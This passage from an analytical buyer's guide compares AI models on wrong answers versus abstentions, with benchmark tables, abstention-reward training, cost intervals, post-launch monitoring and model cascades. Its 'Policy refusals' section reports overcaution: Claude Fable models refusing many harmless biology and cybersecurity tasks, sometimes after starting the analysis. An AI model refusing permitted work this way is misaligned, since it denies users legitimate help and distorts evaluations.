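| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 |
| Rescaled filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 |
| Best retrained model | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 |

The score gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, so it ranks methods in the same order as c − Lw at a given threshold. The selector answered 50% more questions than the filter, with a lower error rate. Training three selectors took 1.9 hours on a single machine, while retraining twelve models took 23.7 hours.

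The gain didn't carry over well to other questions. On a second dataset, the selector still did better than the filter but scored −1.2, worse than never answering. Moon found the same weakness in a rescaled threshold. When Moon fitted the threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to PopQA at 75%, the model answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than never answering. When Moon fitted it on PopQA and applied it to the trivia questions, the model was too cautious, but the threshold did no harm.

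The labelled questions should therefore resemble those the system will receive, but a deployer may not need many. For one 7-billion-parameter model, Moon's outside threshold lost points with 100 labelled questions, came out slightly ahead with 200, and gained only a little more with 2,540.

### Training with a reward for abstaining

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. The usual reward encourages guessing for the same reason that accuracy scoring does. Mohamadi and colleagues instead use a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer.

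They trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B with different penalties on the harder problems in MATH, the competition mathematics set.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The version trained with a penalty of 1 gave 1 fewer right answer and 5 fewer wrong ones per hundred than the version trained with no penalty, so almost anyone who minds errors at all should prefer it. Raising the penalty to 10 removed another 3.5 wrong answers but also nearly 25 right ones, so the resulting model is better than the penalty-1 version only for a buyer whose own penalty for a wrong answer is above about 7.

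So far, training has been better at giving a model a general tendency to abstain than at teaching it to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to read that penalty. It abstained more as the penalty rose, but only by 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 for separately trained models.

The training can also fail by teaching a model whether always answering or always abstaining earns more reward, but not which problems it can solve. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) applies a three-way reward to a model with 1.5 billion parameters that got 70% of its school maths answers right. For such a model, always answering earns a higher average reward than always abstaining as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is below 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. At penalties below that threshold, the trained model went on answering nearly everything.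 At four times the threshold, it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including ones it had previously solved eight times out of eight.

Mohamadi and colleagues saw something similar on logic puzzles, but in one case it was temporary. With a penalty of 10, their model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at step 80. By step 300 that rate had fallen to about 10%, while the model still abstained on nearly all the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. Whether a model learns to abstain selectively may therefore depend on the length of training as well as the penalty.

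Terven and colleagues point out that it is also hard to train a model to abstain if it hardly ever does so to begin with. Training compares the model's responses to a question with one another, and if all of them are answers, the comparison can't show whether abstaining would have been better. Their results varied widely between runs, and none of the changes they made to the training helped consistently.

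A calibration reward trains the model to report its confidence accurately and leaves the threshold to the deployer. One version pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The average score is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It then scores p² on average, so it still gains by finding the answer most likely to be right. This is useful to a deployer because one model can serve many thresholds.

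In practice, training models to report their confidence has had mixed results. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models with one trained this way. That model did as well as theirs when errors carried no penalty, but worse at every other penalty. Moon used examples instead of rewards to train two models to match their reported confidence to a rescaled estimate. This worked on Qwen2.5-7B, but on OLMo 3, two of the three training runs produced a model that gave 29% as its confidence for about 99% of its answers.

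Trained abstention can also be fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3 to abstain according to a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, the model answered only 1% of questions. After the tester added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered more than 93%.

### From one version to the next

Vendors can change a great deal between versions. Artificial Analysis tested three Google models on the original AA-Omniscience questions.

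| Per 100 questions | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 55 | 50 |
| Wrong | 40.5 | 22 | 7.5 |
| Unanswered or partial | 5.5 | 23 | 42.5 |
| Hallucination rate | 88% | about 50% | 15% |

Between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, wrong answers fell by almost half with no loss of accuracy. (In April, after a change to the grading, Artificial Analysis listed the older model's accuracy as 56%, which would make the loss about one point.) The step to Argon did trade away some accuracy, with 5 fewer right answers and 14.5 fewer wrong ones, though Argon may not be the direct successor of the Pro models. These results show that a highly accurate model can learn to abstain, though they don't explain how Google made the models more cautious.

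Hallucination rates can rise or fall from one version to the next. Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher rate than Fable 5, but the rate then fell from about 70% to 57% with Fable 5.2. Buyers should therefore test each new version, whether they rejected the previous one for its errors or chose it for its caution.

There is also evidence that training models to reason with rewards for right answers reduces abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues cite several studies that support this, including *AbstentionBench* (2025) by Kirichenko and colleagues, which covers questions that a model shouldn't answer at all, for example because information is missing or the premise is false. This is consistent with the Gemini results because AA-Omniscience asks questions that have answers the model may not know. A model can get better at recognising gaps in its knowledge while still trying to solve problems that have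 no solution.

Moon's newer results on the stages of training are mixed. In all four model families, training on human or AI preferences increased the models' overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, by an average of 9 percentage points, with almost no change in accuracy. But their scores under a stated 75% threshold improved at the same stage.

### Can the cautious model be made to answer more?

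The more accurate model can usually be made to abstain. On factual questions, most of the answers a model adds when it abstains less are wrong. When only correct answers earned credit in Kalai and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and about 9% of its added answers were right.

Zong and colleagues measured this more directly by making models give their best guess after abstaining under I-CALM. By their published rates, about 20% of GPT-5 mini's guesses were right, 22% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's and 10% of Llama's. Such guesses are worth having only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.3, meaning a wrong answer is barely worse than no answer.

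With the blunt "I don't know" prompt, GPT-5 mini abstained on more questions that it could have answered. When it then guessed at the questions it had abstained on, it was right about 36% of the time.

Reasoning problems can be different, since a model that fails to solve one may succeed on another attempt. Mohamadi and colleagues retried a model they had trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 1 whenever it abstained, up to 64 attempts in all. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and abstention fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Nearly 80% of the added answers were right. Training with a lower penalty can also help. On MATH, the model trained with a penalty of 1 gave 28 more answers per hundred than the one trained with a penalty of 10, and 88% of the extra answers were right.

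To match Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon would need to get about 76% of its 40 or so added answers right. If it got only 20% right, like GPT-5 mini, it would have about 56 right answers and 35 wrong ones per hundred questions, compared with 79 and 12 for Fable. A buyer can test this by making Argon guess on the test questions it declined and checking whether the share of right guesses is above the buyer's confidence threshold.

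## Will a benchmark ranking hold on one's own cases?

A benchmark ranking usually holds for new questions of the same kind, asked in the same way. It may not hold when the subject, the documents, the settings or the grading differ. A buyer should use leaderboards to shortlist models, then test those models on a sample of real cases.

Artificial Analysis publishes some of the AA-Omniscience questions and keeps the rest private. When version 1.1 launched, the net scores of 86 models on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. The scores match closely, but both sets contain the same kind of question. Jackson and colleagues describe the questions as being in English and calling for a short, exact reply, and few workplaces would use a model only for questions like that.

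### Easier questions and different hard ones

Most workplace questions are easier than the benchmark's, but that alone doesn't change which model to choose. For example, if a firm gets three questions that Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon both answer correctly for every one as hard as the benchmark's, the choice between them stays the same.

| Per 100 questions | Benchmark | Firm |
|---|---|---|
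| Fable 5.2 correct | 79 | 94.75 |
| Fable 5.2 wrong | 12 | 3.00 |
| Argon correct | 48.3 | 87.08 |
| Argon wrong | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Extra correct answers from Fable 5.2 | 30.7 | 7.68 |
| Extra wrong answers from Fable 5.2 | 9.8 | 2.45 |
| Break-even penalty (L*) | 3.1 | 3.1 |

If a share e of the questions are ones that both models answer correctly, the differences between the models in correct and wrong answers are both multiplied by 1 − e. Their ratio doesn't change, so L* stays the same. The gap in cost per question shrinks by the same factor, to a quarter when e = 0.75, so choosing the wrong model does less damage.

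Easy questions do change the comparison with using no model. On the benchmark, if the penalty for a wrong answer is above 6.6, Fable 5.2 does worse than never answering. At the firm, 97% of its answers are right, so that limit rises to about 32.

A different kind of hard question can change L* itself. Suppose that choosing the more accurate model adds 36 correct and 4 wrong answers per hundred tax questions, and 24 correct and 16 wrong per hundred employment questions. L* is then 9 for tax and 1.5 for employment. On an equal mix it is 3, close to the benchmark figure for Fable 5.2 and Argon. L* is 6.7 for a firm with 90% tax questions and 1.7 for one with 90% employment questions. If both firms have a penalty of 3, the first should choose the more accurate model and the second should choose the other.

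### Subject

The leaders on AA-Omniscience differed by subject. Jackson and colleagues found that, at the benchmark's launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. A hospital that chose the overall leader would have passed over the model with the best health score.

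Specialised training can make a larger difference. *PhantomBench* (2026) compares Google's general model Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma 4B, a medical model of the same size. On biomedical prompts, the general model hallucinated 90% of the time and the medical model 47%.

Rerunning the public questions may not give buyers a dependable result for their own field. The original public set had 600 questions on 42 topics, or about 14 per topic, which Jackson and colleagues warn is too few for reliable results by domain.

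### Search tools and supplied documents

AA-Omniscience gives models no documents, but many workplaces use retrieval, in which software searches a document collection and passes the most relevant extracts to the model. Retrieval can reverse which models abstain more often. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often three models, now old, abstained with and without documents.

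| Share of questions unanswered | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Gemini went from the most cautious of the three models to the least. Some of the drop in abstention was welcome because the documents often contained the answer. But when they didn't, the models still gave many wrong answers.

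Documents can also help a model abstain when it can't answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft, using only wiki pages from before April 2025. The wiki documented the features in 300 of the questions only after that date, so the right response to those was to abstain. On average, the models abstained on 17.1% of these 300 questions without documents and 56.4% with five extracts.

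Letting the models ask for up to two further rounds of retrieval then undid part of the gain. The figure dropped to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, a model correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage on Magma Cubes and answered from that. A buyer therefore needs to test each model with the retrieval system planned for deployment.

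### Unanswerable questions

Every AA-Omniscience question has an answer, but some questions asked in a workplace can't be answered from its files. Thakur and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate, but that size was not significantly associated with admitting ignorance on unanswerable questions. A model can therefore rank first on answerable questions without ranking first on unanswerable ones.

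Let u be the share of unanswerable questions, and let v be the share of these to which a model gives an answer, which is always wrong. The break-even penalty becomes

L* = (1 − u)(cA − cB) / [(1 − u)(wA − wB) + u(vA − vB)],

where c and w now describe the answerable questions only. No published figures give v for Fable 5.2 and Argon. As a rough guess, suppose each treats an unanswerable question like one it doesn't know, so that v equals its hallucination rate, 57% for Fable and 4% for Argon. With no unanswerable questions, L* is 3.1. If one question in ten is unanswerable, it drops to about 2.0, and if one in five is, to about 1.3. A buyer with a penalty of 2.5 would choose Fable on the leaderboard figures and Argon with 10% unanswerable questions.

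### Reasoning effort

More reasoning can make one model more cautious and another less cautious. The March 2026 leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues listed two models at different settings. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 43.8 | 44.8 |
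| Claude Opus 4.6, no reasoning | 45.2 | 41.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 46.4 | 32.9 |

At the lower effort settings, the Claude model gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and L* is about 1.9. At the higher settings, it gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. A buyer who compares scores at maximum effort but runs a cheaper setting may be relying on the wrong figures.

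Other tests don't show a consistent effect of reasoning on abstention either. In the Minecraft test, turning on reasoning without providing documents made 8 of 13 models significantly less likely to admit ignorance, and none more likely. With documents, the effect varied by model. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini correctly left code alone in 61.5% of cases at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at extra-high effort, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect.

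### The grader

Replacing the AI model that grades the answers can also change scores. In its August update, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader for AA-Omniscience. Most models moved by less than a point on the company's Intelligence Index. Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, though changes to the other tests may explain much of that. A change of that size matters only when two models have close scores.

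The grading rule can affect results more than the choice of grader. Asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides, one model in the Minecraft test replied that no such item exists and that it therefore provides 0. The item did exist, but the wiki documented it only after the cut-off. Thakur and colleagues don't count such a denial as an admission of ignorance, because the model couldn't have known whether the item existed. When they reran the analysis with a lenient rule that counted such denials, the benefit of retrieval remained but their findings about reasoning changed.

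AA-Omniscience requires precise answers. Its grader is instructed to mark "1.5" as wrong when the reference answer is software version 1.5.0. An office that accepts such answers would get different values of c and w from the same responses.

### Policy refusals

A model's safety rules can change its ranking more than the choice of grader can. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, found that Claude Fable 5 refused many questions about biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had Claude Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable refused. The company also calculated a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, the second method cut Fable's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Fable dropped from second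 place to 94th. Its score on the broader Vals Index hardly changed.

The company did the same for two later models, as Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and Vals AI (2026) report.

| Model and test | Substitute's answers counted | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |
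| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Opus 5, MMLU Pro | 91.59% | 91.58% |

Neither column measures what the model knows. On SRE Bench, a substitute helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The two scores imply that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the other 67 tasks (42%), and that 32 of the 195 assisted tasks succeeded (16%). The 67 may have been easier, so 42% isn't a fair estimate for the whole test either. A buyer should use the column that matches the planned set-up. Anthropic's API returned no answer to a flagged question unless the caller had turned the substitute on.

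LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused harmless biology tasks as well as dangerous ones. On most of LatchBio's benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had begun its analysis.

Counting refusals as admissions of ignorance makes a model look better at abstaining than it is. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and admits ignorance on the other 10. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions not answered correctly that it answers wrongly, is 10/20, or 50%. If a safety rule then blocks one question in five, regardless of difficulty, the model gives 64 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, and leaves 28 questions unanswered. The hallucination rate falls to 8/36, or 22%, although the model is no better at recognising what it doesn't know. The rule removed 16 correct answers and only 2 wrong ones, whereas good abstention removes mostly wrong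 ones.

AA-Omniscience is exposed to this problem because its grader's instructions put refusals and admissions of ignorance in the same category. The substitute further complicates the case of Fable 5, because it handled about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, including some from AA-Omniscience (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

A refusal may cost the buyer as much as any other deferral, so refusals should count as unanswered cases when calculating costs. They also need their own column in the results, because they cluster by subject, so a laboratory may see far more of them than occurred in the benchmark, and because the vendor can change the safety rule at any time without changing the model.

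### Choosing the test cases

The buyer's own test should start with a random sample of real questions from recent months, because staff who pick questions by hand tend to remember the unusual ones. An expert should write the reference answers before seeing either model's answers.

Test questions should keep the surrounding detail that real users include. Thakur and colleagues put a short description of what a player was doing before each question. When they removed the description, all ten models they tested got better at admitting when they didn't know the answer. Leaving out such detail would therefore make the models look better at this than they would be in real use.

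A random sample may contain few unanswerable questions, so the buyer should add some. One method is to take real questions and remove the page with the answer from the document collection. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a fuller version, which tests the model on each question with good documents, with partly unhelpful ones, with the answer missing, and with a plausible falsehood in place of the answer. The model should answer in the first two cases and abstain in the others.

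A model that remembers an answer from training can still give it after the page is removed. Thakur and colleagues therefore took their unanswerable questions from pages newer than the collection and asked models those questions without documents, to check whether any already knew the answers. They also dropped questions containing words such as "new" or "recently", which would have hinted that they were unanswerable. A firm can do something similar by asking about a policy it issued last month and leaving that policy out of the documents.

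The answerable questions matter just as much, because a model can do well on the unanswerable ones by abstaining too often. Thakur and colleagues tested a small model before and after it was trained to abstain. After training, it admitted ignorance on 89% of the unanswerable questions, up from 36%, but attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also found that models differed greatly in how often they abstained when the documents contained the answer.

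If the test has a higher proportion of unanswerable questions than the buyer sees at work, the buyer should calculate the shares separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, then weight them by how common each kind is in practice.

### Running and grading

Both models should get the same questions, with the prompt, documents, reasoning effort and safety settings planned for real use. Each should answer every question several times, because a model can answer correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

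Artificial Analysis runs its benchmark only once per model. Jackson and colleagues justify this with ten repeat runs of a sample of models, whose net scores had a standard deviation below 0.005. That is half a point if the scale runs from −1 to 1, as seems likely. Their benchmark has 6,000 questions, and with 1,000 the same variation would be about √6 times as large, or 1.2 points. Repeat runs reduce this part of the uncertainty, but asking 3,000 different questions once is a better guide to performance on next month's cases than asking 1,000 questions three times.

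Graders should see the answers in random order without the models' names. They need separate categories for correct answers, wrong answers, admissions of ignorance and policy refusals. They also need a rule for replies that fall in between, such as "I don't know, but it is probably 50 mg". Under the AA-Omniscience instructions, a similar reply counts as not attempted. A hospital might reasonably count the 50 mg reply as an answer, since a nurse could act on it.

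An AI model can do most of the grading if people check a sample. In the Minecraft test, the AI judge agreed with the majority of three people on 96% of 70 replies when labelling them as answers, denials or admissions of ignorance. When scoring accuracy, the AI judges agreed with people better than people agreed with one another (0.66 against 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A judge from a vendor whose models aren't in the test is preferable, because two of the AI judges slightly favoured models from their own families.

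### How many cases are enough?

A model that makes no errors in 300 test answers may still have a true error rate of about 1%. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 answers is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. That makes 1% the approximate upper limit on the error rate at the usual 95% confidence level. For any test with no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers.

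| Answers with no errors | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When a model makes some errors, the margin of error on its wrong share w, measured on n cases, is about 1.96 × √(w(1 − w)/n). For a wrong share of 2% on 1,000 cases, this is 0.9 percentage points, so the true share could be from about 1.1% to 2.9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. For the hospital where a wrong dose costs €577 on average, a margin of 0.9 points means the estimated cost per question could be off by about €5 in either direction, a quarter of the cost of a deferral.

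Rare but serious questions need a larger share of the test than of the workload. If one question in ten is serious, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 100 of them, and even a perfect result on those is consistent with a true error rate of 3%. The buyer can instead include 300 serious questions and weight the results to match the real workload.

### An interval for the difference in cost

The choice depends on the difference in cost between the two models, so that is the figure that needs an interval. For each case, the buyer calculates what model A's response would cost and subtracts what model B's would cost. If the average difference over n cases is d and the standard deviation is s, the 95% interval is

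d ± 1.96 × s/√n.

When each model answers several times, the buyer should average its costs for each case first.

Suppose our firm, which pays €10 for a deferral and €40 for an error, tests both models on 1,000 cases. The results are invented.

| | B correct | B wrong | B unanswered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 780 | 5 | 115 | 900 |
| A wrong | 5 | 5 | 30 | 40 |
| A unanswered | 15 | 0 | 45 | 60 |
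| Total | 800 | 10 | 190 | 1,000 |

In the test, model A costs an average of €2.20 per case and model B costs €2.30. The difference has a standard deviation of €7.48 across cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from A being €0.56 cheaper to A being €0.36 more expensive. The firm therefore can't tell from this test which model is cheaper. Narrowing the margin of error to €0.10 would take about 21,500 cases, so the firm would do better to choose on price or speed.

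For a firm that loses €100 on each error, the same results show that B is the better choice. A costs €1.70 more per case, with an interval from €0.54 to €2.86.

Testing both models on the same cases makes the interval narrower, because the many cases on which they do equally well add no noise. If the first firm had tested the models on separate sets of cases, it would have needed about 70% more cases per model for the same precision.

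### Why a fixed threshold can stop working

A threshold that works in the test can fail later even if the model never changes. Suppose a caller accepts answers with a confidence score of at least 80%. On familiar questions, 98% of the accepted answers are right. On questions about new rules, the model is overconfident and only 80% are right. If 5% of accepted answers concern new rules, the overall selective error is 2.9%. If a change in the law raises that share to 40%, the selective error rises to 9.2%. Coverage may stay the same, so a caller who tracks only coverage could miss the increase.

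Moon's results showed that a threshold fitted on labelled questions depends on the mix of questions in that sample. The mix would not matter only if the scores were true probabilities for every kind of question, and few models come close to that.

The documents can also go out of date, as in the Minecraft test, where models denied the existence of things added after the cut-off. The vendor may update the model or its safety rules. Even without these changes, the costs may change, for example because staff become busier.

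### What to monitor after launch

The deployer can track some warning signs without grading answers: coverage, the spread of confidence scores, the mix of subjects and languages, and how often the search finds nothing useful. Policy refusals and answers from a substitute model need separate counts. Substitute answers can be easy to miss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, with Fable 5, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer.

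None of these signs would reliably reveal the change in the law, because the accepted answers looked as confident as before. Somebody has to grade a random sample of answers to detect it. Complaints can't replace the sample, because users report only the errors they notice, and the unnoticed ones do the most damage.

A modest sample can catch a large rise in the error rate. Suppose the deployer grades 100 accepted answers a week and investigates if 8 or more are wrong. At the original error rate of 2.9%, this raises a false alarm about once every two years. At 9.2%, the chance of an alarm is 71% in the first week and 92% within two weeks. A rise from 2.9% to 4% would take much longer to detect, so a deployer who can't tolerate a rise that small needs a larger sample.

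The deployer should also have the model guess at some of the questions it left unanswered, as in the test for Argon, and grade those guesses. If most are right, the threshold has become too strict.

Whenever the model, the prompt, the documents or the safety settings change, the deployer should rerun the original test on both models before relying on the old threshold. The test also needs fresh cases, or it will only measure performance on old questions. If the new results show that L* has moved past the deployer's own penalty, the model that lost the first comparison is now the better choice.

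## Is it better to combine the models than to choose between them?

Combining two models can work better than choosing one, but the gain depends mostly on whether they fail on the same questions, which published scores don't show. If Gemini 4 Argon answers first and Claude Fable 5.2 gets only the questions Argon declines, the pair might give 8 more correct answers per hundred questions than Fable alone, or it might give no more.

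That arrangement is a cascade. A deployer can also use one model as a veto on the other, showing users an answer only when the two agree. Another option is a router, which reads each question and picks the model that will answer it.

### Argon first and Fable second

In the cascade, every question goes to Argon first. If Argon answers, the user gets that answer. The question goes to Fable only if Argon abstains, and the user then gets Fable's answer, or nothing if Fable abstains too.

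Of every 100 AA-Omniscience questions, Argon answers 48.3 correctly and 2.2 wrongly. The other 49.5 go to Fable. Fable answers 79 of the full 100 correctly and 12 wrongly, and leaves 9 unanswered, but the combined result depends on how it does on those 49.5.

Suppose that, among the questions Argon answers, Fable gets the same ones right and the same ones wrong. Then 48.3 of Fable's correct answers and 2.2 of its wrong ones are on questions that Argon has already answered. Fable adds 30.7 correct answers and 9.8 wrong ones on the rest, so the cascade gets 79 correct and 12 wrong, the same as Fable alone.

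If the two models' results are independent, Argon's abstentions don't help predict how Fable will do. Fable would then get 79% of the 49.5 questions right, which adds 39.1 correct answers, and 12% wrong, which adds 5.9 errors.

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon alone | 48.3 | 2.2 | 49.5 | 41.7 |
| Fable 5.2 alone | 79 | 12 | 9 | 43 |
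| Cascade, results overlap | 79 | 12 | 9 | 43 |
| Cascade, results independent | 87.4 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 63 |

The firm that pays €10 for a deferral and €40 for an error would pay €570 per hundred questions with the first cascade and €370 with the second, even though the published shares are the same for both.

The cascade can't do much worse than Fable alone, because the two differ only on questions that Argon answers, and Argon gets just 2.2 of those wrong. In the worst case, Fable would have gotten all 2.2 right, and the cascade would give 76.8 correct answers and 14.2 wrong ones.

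For a buyer who would otherwise use Argon alone, passing the questions it declines to Fable adds both correct and wrong answers. The break-even penalty for a wrong answer is 3.1 if the results overlap and 6.6 if they are independent. Above that penalty, it is better to leave those questions unanswered.

### The table of joint outcomes

The buyer can find out which case applies by running both models on the same questions and counting how often each combination of outcomes occurs. In the firm's invented test of models A and B on 1,000 cases, B, the cautious model, got 800 right and 10 wrong and abstained on 190. Of those 190, A got 115 right and 30 wrong and abstained on 45. A cascade with B first would have given 915 correct answers and 40 wrong ones.

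The same table gives the results of the other designs. A veto lets through the 780 cases that both models got right and at most the 5 that both got wrong. A perfect router always picks the model with the better outcome, so its result is the upper limit for any method of choosing between the two responses.

| | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Cost per case, €40 errors | Cost per case, €100 errors |
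|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 900 | 40 | 60 | €2.20 | €4.60 |
| B alone | 800 | 10 | 190 | €2.30 | €2.90 |
| Cascade, B then A | 915 | 40 | 45 | €2.05 | €4.45 |
| Veto | 780 | 5 | 215 | €2.35 | €2.65 |
| Perfect router | 920 | 5 | 75 | €0.95 | €1.25 |

Apart from the perfect router, the cascade is cheapest when an error costs €40 and the veto is cheapest when an error costs €100, but neither advantage is certain. The cascade saves €0.15 per case compared with A alone, with a 95% interval from an extra cost of €0.11 to a saving of €0.41.

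The interval is wide because the cascade and A have different outcomes in only 25 of the 1,000 cases. In 15, B correctly answers a case that A declined. In 5, B is right where A would have been wrong, and in the other 5 the reverse is true. A true share anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2% could easily produce 5 cases in 1,000.

The buyer can enlarge this test with little extra grading. Where both models give the same answer, the cascade and A do equally well, whether or not the answer is right. An expert therefore has to grade only the cases that B answers and A answers differently or declines, which is at most 30 of the 1,000 here. With the effort it takes to grade 1,000 cases, the buyer could compare the two designs on more than 30,000.

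For a veto, the buyer also needs to record whether the models' answers matched when both were wrong, because the veto would not block a wrong answer that both models gave.

### Language models often fail together

Studies of other models suggest that Argon and Fable are closer to the overlapping case than to the independent one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. In another set, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

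More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This makes combining two leading models less promising, though the models tested are now old.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means that one model's errors give no information about the other's and 1 means that the models always fail together. A formula from survey sampling turns this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

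k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation),

where k is the number of models. For Kohli's panel it gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. At that correlation, no number of additional models would bring the total above about 2.6.

For two models, their failure rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation ρ between their failures determine how often both fail:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study models that check claims for one another. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. This overlap can be at most 5%, which happens when the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts.

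To apply the formula to Argon and Fable, we count any response other than a correct answer as a failure, so Argon fails on 51.7% of questions and Fable on 21%. If their failures were independent, at least one model would be right on 89% of questions. That falls to 81% with Kohli's correlation of 0.39, and to 84% with 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written verdicts. A cascade can't be right when both models fail, so it would probably add at most 2 to 5 correct answers per 100 questions to Fable's 79, well below the 8 it would add if failures were independent. These estimates are rough because both correlations come from tasks with a few fixed options and from models that weren't allowed to abstain.

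Models from two vendors can still make the same errors. Gorbett and colleagues used small classifiers to read 15 models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families rather than the same one lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The number of errors two models share also depends on each model's own error rate, so a less accurate partner can cancel the benefit of mixing families.

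Correlations between pairs of models are not enough to predict how often three or more models will all fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that two groups of models can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often this happens. On 17 of 330 competition maths problems (5.2%), all 67 models that Chen tested were wrong. The estimate from the pairwise correlations was 2.1%.

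A multiple-choice test can make a combination of models look more promising than it will be for staff who type open questions. Chen asked models 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. For each question, at least one model answered correctly when given the options, but all the models got the same 10 wrong without them.

### What a veto buys

To run a veto, the deployer can again ask Argon first. If Argon abstains, the user gets no answer. Otherwise, Fable gets the same question without seeing Argon's reply, and the user gets an answer only if the two models' answers match. For written answers, a program or third model has to decide whether they match, and will sometimes be wrong.

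If the results overlap, the veto keeps all of Argon's 48.3 correct answers and, of its 2.2 errors, blocks those where Fable gives a different wrong answer. If Kim and colleagues' 60% applied here, about 1.3 errors would remain, and the veto would be better than Argon alone at every penalty. If the results are independent, the veto leaves 38.2 correct answers and at most 0.3 wrong ones. It beats Argon alone only at penalties above about 5, because it blocks about 10 correct answers to stop about 2 wrong ones.

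Agreement among models is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, well above the 72.0% accuracy of a majority vote on all items. But nine models with the same error rates whose errors were independent would have been right almost every time they were unanimous. Some of the errors are debatable, because the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

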